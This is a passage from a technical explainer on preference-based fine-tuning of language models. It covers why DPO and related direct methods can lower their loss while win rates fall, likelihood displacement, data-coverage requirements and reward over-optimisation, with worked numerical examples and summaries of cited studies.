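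This may help explain why small models do badly. It doesn't explain the hump, because the reliance on length was strongest at small KL budgets, where over-optimisation was mildest.

### Many policies have the same loss

A more general explanation is that a direct loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, log(π/π₀). Halving the probability of both responses leaves that difference unchanged. The freed probability has to go to other responses, and the loss on that pair doesn't depend on which ones.

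Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible responses and two contradictory labels. One label prefers y₁ to y₂, and the other prefers y₂ to y₁. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3. With z = β log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)), the total DPO loss is

log(1 + exp(−z)) + log(1 + exp(z)).

This is lowest at z = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, or 1.386. Every policy that makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely reaches the minimum. The table uses a beta of 1.

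| Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.386 | 0.41 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.386 | 0.46 |
| approaching 0, 0, 1 | 1.386 | 1.10 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.504 | 0.20 |

The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0), which never gives the uncompared response, has the same loss as (0, 0, 1), which always gives it. The loss at (0, 0, 1) is taken as a limit because the log-ratio is undefined there. The policy in the last row stays closer to the reference model than either but has a higher loss.

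The same argument works for a whole dataset. Let v be a long list containing the log-ratio of every possible response to every prompt. For each pair i, let qᵢ be a list of the same length, with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The loss is then

Σ f(β qᵢ · v).

Any change u to the log-ratios leaves the loss unchanged if qᵢ · u = 0 for every pair i. Many such changes exist because there are far more possible responses than pairs. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if one of these changes affects the compared responses, and every prompt has at least one uncompared response, then infinitely many policies minimise the loss while putting probability on responses outside the data.

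Contradictory labels keep the example simple because they give DPO's loss a minimum at a finite margin. When the labels agree, there is no such minimum, but the policy can still lower both probabilities together without affecting the loss.

RLHF would have a single optimum here, even though the reward model's score for y₃ would also be unchecked. If the three scores were equal, that optimum would be the reference model.

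Real networks cannot set each probability independently, so the existence of bad minima doesn't prove that training reaches them. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 27 possible sequences of three actions. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of the sequences, then trained it on one preference between two of those three. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the network tended to move much of its probability to a few sequences outside the data, and the compared sequences often lost probability. Repeated DPO runs ended with quite different distributions. This is an extreme case, because they used a single preference pair to exaggerate the shortage of data.

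Rafailov and colleagues also explain why a low beta could make matters worse. A policy trained this way implies a value for each unfinished response, which depends on the values of the possible next tokens:

V = β log Σ π₀(t) · exp(q(t)/β),

where q(t) is the value of continuing with token t. With a high beta, V is close to the average over tokens that the reference model would write. With a low beta, it is close to the highest value of any token, including tokens that never appear at that point in the data. Suppose one token has a value of 0 and a reference probability of 0.99, while an overrated token has a value of 2 and a probability of 0.01. V is 0.06 when beta is 1 but 1.08 when beta is 0.2. One overrated token can therefore raise the implied value of all the text leading up to it.

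### Why the built-in restraint weakens

Near the start of training, direct losses contain a squared term that acts like a KL penalty. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, worked out what this term does when the pairs come from the reference model and the policy has moved away. Write a(y) for log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and K for KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. The gradient of the squared term is

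2 · E[(a(y) + K) · ∇log π(y)].

Training moves against this gradient. The part containing K pushes down the probability of both responses in a pair, more strongly as the policy moves away. The part containing a(y) pushes up the probability of responses that have become less likely. Since the average of a(y) is −K, the two parts together push on a response only according to how its log-ratio differs from the average. This evens out the log-ratios without bringing their average back to zero. If every response in a finite dataset lost the same fraction of its probability, the squared term would provide no restraint.

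Nguyen and colleagues compared this gradient with that of a true KL penalty in a problem with four responses. At high beta, the two pointed in nearly the same direction. As beta fell and the policy moved further away, they quickly diverged and could even point in partly opposite directions.

### What the preference data have to cover

More varied comparisons leave fewer responses unchecked. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove how much coverage each kind of method needs, assuming that the compared responses come from the reference model. Offline contrastive methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage, which means that some number C satisfies

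π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ C

for every possible policy, prompt and response. Since a policy could always give the same response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. This is a severe requirement for text. A 20-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about one in a million, so C would have to be at least a million.

Their proof that DPO can fail without global coverage uses three responses, one of which, y₃, the reference model never produces. If the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by a small amount δ, their probabilities are too low by a factor of exp(−δ/β), and the remaining probability, 1 − exp(−δ/β), goes to y₃. With δ = 0.1, y₃ gets about 10% of the probability when β is 1 and 63% when β is 0.1. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because the reference model gives y₃ zero probability. A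 real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite.

On-policy training with a reward model needs only local coverage, where the bound on π/π₀ applies to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Moving away from the reference model can raise the average score by at most 2R, so at any larger divergence the KL penalty would exceed the gain. For both methods, the bound on how far the policy falls short of the optimum is proportional to √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the rewards on the data. The multiplier is the global coverage number for DPO and the local coverage number for RLHF. The local number is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

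This advantage depends on bounded scores. Developers often clip or normalise the reward model's output, while DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. If the reward model's score for y₃ had no limit, RLHF would fail in the same way. The bound can also be loose. With R = 5 and a beta of 0.1, it allows 100 nats, far beyond the peak in many experiments.

Ideally, a method would need coverage only of the responses that a good policy gives. Barla and colleagues argue that DPO and standard RLHF both need broader coverage, because they treat estimated rewards as exact. In one of their simulations, the data contained the best of three responses 93% of the time and the others 4% and 3%. Their coverage measure is about 1.1 (1/0.93) for a policy that always gives the best response and about 33 (1/0.03) for one that always gives the rarest. DPO did worse here than methods that are cautious about uncertain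 rewards, because a few noisy comparisons could make a rare response look best.

Fresh samples reduce the problem even with DPO's loss. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a version of DPO that collects new comparisons from the current policy in each round. With large enough batches, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better. The number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the target grows with log(1/ε), whereas for any method that samples only from the starting model, it grows at least as fast as 1/ε² in the worst case. Making ε ten times smaller therefore adds only a fixed number of comparisons on-policy, but can require a hundred times as many offline.

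Coverage may not be the whole explanation in practice. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Tang and others in which the offline data's coverage did not convincingly explain why on-policy training did better.

### How a preferred response can become less likely

A direct loss falls whenever the rejected response loses probability faster than the preferred one, even if both become less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven works that report this. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes both probabilities falling steadily during DPO in a very large model, even when the preferred responses were of high quality.

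Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

To find the cause, they reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to indicate whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then trained it with DPO on one random prompt. These are averages over ten prompts, with the lower probability taken at the point of the largest drop:

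| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Researchers had previously attributed displacement to long responses, interference between training examples or the initial fine-tuning. Long responses and interference cannot be the cause here, and displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the fine-tuning. Results were similar when IPO replaced DPO.

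Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a language model computes probabilities. The model represents the text so far as a vector h, the hidden embedding, and each possible next token z as a vector W_z, the token's unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. DPO training widens the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens' logits by moving h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Because every logit depends on h, this also changes the logit of every other token z, in proportion to the inner product of W_z with that direction. If each logit were a separate parameter, a DPO step would raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected token's and leave the rest unchanged, so the preferred token would always become more probable.

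A made-up example with one-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can gain when a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never". Let the unembedding of "No" be −1, that of "Never", a stronger denial, −2, and that of "Yes" +1. The direction W⁺ − W⁻ is then −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards "Yes". Increasing h by 1 gives:

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
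| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

If the policy starts at the reference model and beta is 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", but the policy now answers "Yes" almost half the time.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises work on a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all responses to the one that was already most likely under the model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that, in longer responses, a few outlier tokens with sharp drops in probability account for a significant part of the displacement.

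### Which pairs cause displacement

For responses of more than one token, displacement also depends on how similar the two responses are in the model's hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues turn this into a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

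CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where the first term is an inner product and the second a squared length. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset, before any preference training.

The researchers tested the CHES score on two preference datasets. They ranked the preference pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always had larger drops in the log-probability of the preferred responses, while in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses became more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity, one based on the number of edits separating the responses and the other on their final embeddings, did not predict displacement. The CHES score tends to be higher when the rejected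 response is longer than the preferred one, so the researchers also defined a length-normalised version.

Displacement made models refuse fewer unsafe requests in an experiment meant to train them to refuse more. Each request was paired with two responses sampled from the model itself before training, with refusals marked as preferred. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on test prompts. Sampling responses once from the starting model therefore does not prevent displacement.

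Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it improved refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more brought the drop back. Filtering discarded most of the data, which may be too much to lose when the pairs are less repetitive than these.

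### When a fall in likelihood is expected

Some fall in the probability of preferred responses is normal. Rafailov and colleagues consider the common case where the reference model has already been trained on the preferred responses and roughly reproduces their distribution. The average log-ratio of the preferred responses is then about −KL(π₀ ‖ π). This is zero at the start and negative once the policy differs from the reference model, so any improvement lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

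Song and colleagues object that it is more realistic to assume that the reference model generates both responses in a pair. The argument then applies to the average over preferred and rejected responses. If m is the average gap between their log-ratios, the preferred responses have an average log-ratio of

m/2 − KL(π₀ ‖ π).

The preferred responses gain log-probability on average only if half the gap exceeds the divergence. With a gap of 2 nats and a divergence of 1.5 nats, they lose half a nat on average, even though the policy has learned to favour them over the rejected ones.

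In the TL;DR experiments, Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the fall in the log-probability of held-out preferred responses. The win rate rose with moderate falls, then declined with larger ones as over-optimisation set in. It also rose and then declined when they plotted it against KL divergence.

When training lowers the probability of preferred responses, the outcome depends on which other responses gain it. Song and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. The training data compared only 50 of the responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and on-policy training with a reward model lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the unseen best one, because the shared features let the policy generalise from the comparisons to better responses.

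Shared features can also lead to wrong inferences. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO, choosing from a restricted set of policies, wrongly infers high rewards for responses outside the data, which makes the preferred responses less likely. Song and colleagues removed the shared features by using 500 unrelated responses, half of which were covered by the data. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about which of those responses were good.

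## Why can the loss of a direct method fall while its win rate falls too?

A direct loss measures how well the policy's implicit rewards fit a fixed set of comparisons, while the win rate depends on the responses the policy generates. For direct methods, a falling loss on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that the model is improving, though it is good evidence in most supervised learning.

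### Loss and win rate in experiments

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, then plotted win rates against the loss and against reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward favours the preferred response. They found little or no relation with DPO and SLiC. With IPO, reward accuracy and win rate rose together slightly, but only because larger models did better on both. Among models of the same size, reward accuracy had no clear relation to win rate, and the results for the loss were similar. These measures could therefore help someone choose between a small model and a large one, but not between two training runs of the same model.

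A larger test on newer models had similar results. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and beta. They scored each model on four chat benchmarks judged by another language model, and on seven fixed tests of skills such as mathematics and commonsense reasoning. They graded each combination by its regret, which is 0 for the best combination at a given model size and 1 for the worst.

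Choosing the combination with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed tests. If scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst, choosing at random would average 0.5. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst ones left the model worse than it started.

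Part of the problem is that beta rescales the DPO loss, so losses at different values of beta are not directly comparable. But even with beta fixed, the rank correlation between a lower loss and a better overall score ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. These correlations are noisy because each is based on a few learning rates, with a single run per setting.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) followed a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through one epoch of DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogue comparisons. GPT-4 judged 500 of the model's responses at successive checkpoints. The win rate rose at first and later fell, while the training loss and the test loss both kept falling, whereas ordinary overfitting would have made the test loss rise.

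### Ranking accuracy is not reward accuracy

Chen and colleagues mainly studied ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Reward accuracy instead compares how much each response's probability has changed relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.10, and training changes these to 0.03 and 0.06. The preferred response's probability has tripled and the rejected one's has fallen, so the implicit reward favours the preferred response. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, because it is twice as likely to give the rejected response as the preferred one.

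Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, cite earlier evidence that after DPO training, the order of the implicit rewards matches the order of the probabilities on only about half of pairs.

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy in openly available models and found that most preference-trained ones scored below 60% on common datasets. These are some of their results on the HH-RLHF test set:

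| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ranking accuracy, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Tulu 2 7B, after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% |
| Zephyr 7B, before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.2% | 52.0% |

Scores fall below 50% partly because preferred responses tend to be longer, and each extra token lowers a response's probability. The length-normalised version corrects for this by comparing the geometric mean probability per token, but a model doesn't sample its responses from that quantity. The scores for UltraFeedback are far lower, at 1% to 4%, because the model had to rank four responses in exactly the right order, which has a 1 in 24 chance of happening at random.

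These models had not necessarily trained on the datasets used to test them, so a low score could just mean that their training did not carry over. To find out how much accuracy training could achieve at best, Chen and colleagues worked out what a perfectly optimised policy would do. If a share α of people prefer y⁺ to y⁻, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(α/(1 − α)), and the ideal policy for both DPO and RLHF satisfies

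π⋆(y⁺)/π⋆(y⁻) = π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

With α = 0.8 and a beta of 0.1, the last factor is 4¹⁰, which is about a million, or 13.9 nats. The ideal policy would correct every pair on which the reference model favoured the rejected response by less than this, but not pairs with larger errors, so even perfect training can leave some pairs ranked wrongly.

On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, four preference-trained models had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%, far below the median ideal of 93% to 99% over a range of betas. With length normalisation, the models reached 53% to 54%, and the ideal was 73% to 98%. The ideal is probably too high, because when all annotators agreed, the calculation treated the preference as almost certain, which makes the last factor very large. A larger group might well have been divided.

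### How low the loss must go to correct a ranking

A ranking error in the reference model can survive a large fall in the DPO loss. For one pair, let c be the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response, and m the policy's log-ratio in favour of the preferred one:

c = log(π₀(y⁻)/π₀(y⁺)), m = log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)).

Rearranging the four probabilities in the DPO loss gives

loss = −log σ(β(m + c)).

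The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so m starts at −c and the loss at log 2, or 0.693. The loss falls steadily as m rises. The ranking is correct once m reaches zero, where the loss equals −log σ(βc). The policy therefore ranks the pair correctly if and only if

loss ≤ −log σ(βc).

Reward accuracy has a fixed threshold, since the implicit reward is right whenever the loss is below 0.693. The threshold for ranking accuracy depends on how wrong the reference model was. With a beta of 0.1:

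| c (nats) | Loss at which the ranking is just correct | Weight on the update at that point |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

In the top row, the reference model already favours the preferred response, and the ranking stays correct unless the loss nearly doubles. In the bottom row, the loss has to fall by 99% before the ranking becomes correct. By then DPO's weight on the pair has shrunk to about a seventy-fifth of its starting value, so the last part of the correction is very slow.

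A gap of 50 nats is easy to reach in long texts because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If the preferred response has 25 more tokens than the rejected one, and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 2 nats, it starts 50 nats below the rejected one. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones.

Averaged over pairs, loss and reward accuracy can improve while ranking accuracy stays the same. Suppose one pair has c = −10, another has c = 50, and training raises m by 20 nats on both. The loss on each pair falls from 0.693 to 0.127 and reward accuracy reaches 100%, but ranking accuracy stays at 50%.

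Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three runs each. For the Pythia model, they tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. When the validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had started to rise.

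IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly. With a beta of 0.1, its target margin of one unit of implicit reward equals 10 nats, so a policy that meets the target exactly still prefers the rejected response if the reference model favoured that response by more than 10 nats.

### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues describe the same fault in terms of the gradient. They call a pair pessimistic if the reference model favours the rejected response. On such a pair, DPO's update shrinks once the policy has improved enough on the reference model, even if the policy still favours the rejected response. They call this premature satisfaction.

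In their example, beta is 1 and the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats, which makes it about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. Training has cut this gap to 1 nat, so the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely. The weight on the update is σ(−2), or 0.12, down from 0.5 at the start. If the loss did not include the reference model, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.73.

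A better reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yuan and colleagues measured the gap on UltraFeedback pairs with three versions of Llama-3-8B as the reference. The best had already been trained with SimPO, a direct method that uses no reference model and so rewards correct rankings. It was still pessimistic on about 45% of pairs.

Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, ignores the reference model only on pessimistic pairs. In the notation above, the loss changes from −log σ(β(m + c)) to

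−log σ(β(m + min(0, c))).

If the reference model ranks the pair correctly, c is negative and nothing changes. If it doesn't, the c term disappears, and the loss falls below 0.693 exactly when the ranking becomes correct.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, using the same starting model and settings so that only the loss differed. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the HyPO model beat the DPO model 55.9% of the time.

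The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a method that adds two things to the changed loss. It uses a SimPO-trained reference model and requires the preferred response to lead by an extra margin. In an ablation on two Llama-3 models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. Removing both additions reduced that gain by 4.2 points, so the change to the loss accounts for a little over half of it.

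Whether DPO's slowdown is premature depends on the goal. Suppose 80% of people prefer y⁺, beta is 0.1 and the reference model favours y⁻ by 50 nats. The optimal policy for RLHF shifts 13.9 nats towards y⁺, which leaves y⁻ 36 nats ahead, because a larger shift would add more KL penalty than reward. HyPO's optimum has y⁺ 13.9 nats ahead, which takes a shift of 64 nats. HyPO therefore gives up some of the restraint that the reference model provides. Yuan and colleagues also warn that it could amplify mistakes in the data, since the response the reference model favours is sometimes better than the one labelled as preferred.

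Wrong rankings can't explain the late fall in win rate either. In Chen and colleagues' run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on, but ranking accuracy was still rising when the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues also trained models with c multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2. A small factor makes wrong rankings easier to correct, but ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the factor was large, which gives the reference model more influence. They suggest, but did not test directly, that widening the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

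A more basic reason is that a ranking compares two particular texts. If the policy gives one a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the other e⁻¹⁵⁰, it will almost never write either, so correcting their order doesn't improve the responses that people see. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what training does and don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

### Which measures respect the preferences?

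Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, asked what any measure of a policy's quality must look like if it rests on preferences alone. The measure takes the policy, an opponent, a set of prompts and people's preferences, and returns a number. They impose two conditions:

- **Preference-consistency.** Suppose there is one prompt, the policy always gives the same response, and the opponent always gives another. The score must then be h(p), where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response and h is some strictly increasing function.
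- **Prevalence-consistency.** If a policy acts like one policy 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of the first score plus 70% of the second. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Only forms of win rate meet both conditions. The proof takes mixtures apart. Any policy over a finite set of responses is a mixture of policies that each always give one response, and prompts and opponents can be split up in the same way. Prevalence-consistency then makes the total score a weighted average over single cases, and preference-consistency fixes the score of each case as h(p). The result is

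score = E[h(P(y beats y₀))],

averaged over prompts, the policy's responses y and the opponent's responses y₀. If h leaves p unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If h(p) is log(p/(1 − p)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, it is the policy's average reward minus the opponent's.

Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy fail the second condition because they count each pair in the dataset equally, no matter how rarely the policy would write either response.

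### How much do the two conditions assume?

The proof is short because the conditions contain most of the conclusion. Requiring scores to average over mixtures is close to requiring an expected value, and some reasonable measures don't average this way. For instance, a measure that rewards variety would score a policy that alternates between two equally good answers above one that always gives the same answer. Averaging also means that a disastrous response to one prompt in a million barely affects the score.

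Best-of-n sampling is another exception. Suppose one model always gives a good response, a second always gives a bad one, and a third gives each half the time. With a single sample, the third model gives a good response 50% of the time, which is the average of the other two. If a perfect judge picks the better of two samples, the third model's selected response is good 75% of the time, while the average of the other two is still 50%. The theorem still applies if we treat the whole procedure of sampling and selecting as the policy, which is how *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines the win rate. That paper also notes that estimating a win rate does not require the Bradley–Terry model, only how often people prefer one response to another on the relevant pairs.

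The choice of h is left open, and it can change which of two policies ranks higher. Suppose one policy beats the opponent 60% of the time on every response, while another writes two kinds of response equally often, one that wins 99% of the time and one that wins 15%. The first policy has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57%, but the second scores higher on the log-odds version, 1.43 to 0.41, because log-odds give more weight to near-certain wins. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry the best possible policy is the same for all versions, but the ranking of two imperfect policies can still depend on h.

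The preference probability p also averages over people with different preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user prefers A to B with probability σ(10 × (A's utility minus B's)). If 60% of users value A at 0.3 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1, then A wins 57% of comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.18 and B's is 0.40.

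More data of the same kind would not fix this. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee the highest average utility. When k, the multiplier in the formula (10 in the example), is large, the best achievable average is at least about k/2 times what the method delivers in the worst case. For RLHF and DPO, this worst-case ratio is at least about k, and it can be far larger when the policy must also stay near a reference model.

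The theorem therefore shows what conclusions comparisons alone can support. These may be less than a developer wants to know, but they are enough to judge a loss computed from the same comparisons.

### When a lower loss guarantees a higher win rate

Zhang and Ranganath say that an objective has win rate-correspondence if, for some fixed h, any improvement in it means a higher win rate. Any objective that is a form of win rate has this property. The reward term in RLHF is such an objective if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward model is right. Adding the KL penalty weakens the guarantee, since an improvement in the objective then means a higher win rate, a smaller divergence from the reference model, or both. If the reward model is faulty, even this weaker guarantee fails, which is how RLHF over-optimises.

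DPO has neither guarantee. One reason is that its loss weights responses by how often they appear in the data, not by how often the policy generates them. For example, suppose the reference model gives three responses, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and −1, and beta is 1. The data contain a single comparison, in which A beats B, so C never appears.

Against a random draw from the reference model, A wins 68% of the time, B 48% and C 17%. The DPO loss depends only on how much the ratio of A to B has grown:

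| Probabilities of A, B, C | DPO loss | Win rate over the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.470 | 52% |
| 0.35, 0.15, 0.50 | 0.357 | 39% |
| 0.10, 0.02, 0.88 | 0.182 | 22% |
| 5/6, 1/6, 0 | 0.182 | 65% |

In the first four rows, the loss falls at every step, while the win rate rises slightly and then falls sharply. In the fourth row, A is five times as likely as B, so ranking accuracy and reward accuracy are both perfect, but the policy generates C 88% of the time. The last row has the same loss as the fourth and almost three times its win rate.

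The loss would still fall if the data held many comparisons of A and B instead of a single label. If A won 73% of them, matching the true preference, the loss in the fourth row would be 0.615, which is below the starting value. Comparisons with C would help only if there were enough of them. If one pair in twenty recorded A beating C, the loss would still fall, to 0.32, but with one pair in five it would rise to 0.73.

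This also explains why held-out data may not reveal the problem. Validation pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs, so they test whether the policy has learned preferences between responses of that kind. If the collection contains nothing like C, the validation pairs won't either. Pairs drawn from the reference model can also miss a response like C, as in Song and colleagues' example of a response that the reference model never produces.

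A real network does not have to follow the path in the table, but the likelihood displacement described earlier moves it partway along that path. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that lowering the probability of the rejected response without raising that of the preferred one matters most where answers are right or wrong, because making one wrong answer less likely does not make the right one more likely.

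The loss doesn't measure whether the preferred response itself has gained probability, which is sometimes more useful to know. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations on a benchmark of airline, retail, banking and other tasks for AI agents. The sign of the preferred responses' implicit reward was more informative about performance than the margin or the accuracy. This can't be a general rule, because the preferred responses often lose some probability even when a policy is improving.

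### Why fresh samples do not fully close the gap

If training always drew one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and used the exact preference between them, the loss would weight responses correctly. It would still lack win rate-correspondence because of what it measures on each pair.

The DPO loss treats the implicit rewards as a forecast of people's choices and penalises the forecast for being wrong. The win rate depends only on which responses the policy writes and how much people like them. Zhang and Ranganath show the difference with three responses. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 93%. The reference model, which is also the opponent, gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and beta is 1. Two policies compare as follows:

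| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 |
| DPO loss on fresh samples | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate over the reference model | 69% | 71% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Policy P has a lower loss than policy Q, but it also has a lower win rate and is slightly further from the reference model. Q almost never writes C, the worst response, which raises its win rate. But cutting C's probability from 0.4 to 0.01 gives B a much higher implicit reward than C, which implies that people will prefer B to C 97% of the time. They prefer it only 60% of the time, and this overestimate raises Q's loss.

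The differences here are small, and much smaller than in the case with the unseen response. Fresh samples therefore remove what may be the larger source of error. The remaining mismatch disappears at the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF, but training stops before reaching it.

Zhang and Ranganath extend the argument to other direct methods, including IPO, which also average something other than a preference probability over a fixed dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses lacks win rate-correspondence too, and it has a further limit. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, perfect training multiplies each response's probability by its average chance of winning and rescales. The resulting win rate over the starting model is

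0.5 + 2 · Var(w),

where w is a response's average chance of winning against that model, and the variance is over the model's own responses (averaged over prompts if there are several). In the earlier case with rewards of 2, 1 and −1, this gives 57%, however long training continues. Always answering A would win 68% of the time. DPO with enough comparisons of all three responses could approach that figure as beta was lowered, so its weakness lies in the route that training takes, while fine-tuning on preferred responses is limited even at its optimum.

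## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

A more accurate reward model helps best-of-n sampling, but in RLHF it can produce a worse policy than a less accurate model does.

In RLHF, a lower loss or higher reward accuracy on preference pairs may not lead to a better policy, and a higher proxy reward may not mean a higher win rate. The second gap is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the general problem objective mismatch. Developers use three different objectives to train the reward model, train the policy and evaluate the result, but they tend to assume that success at one stage leads to success at the next.

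In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues (2024) measured reward model accuracy and policy quality in a synthetic setting with a known gold reward. They found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

### Scores that are too close together

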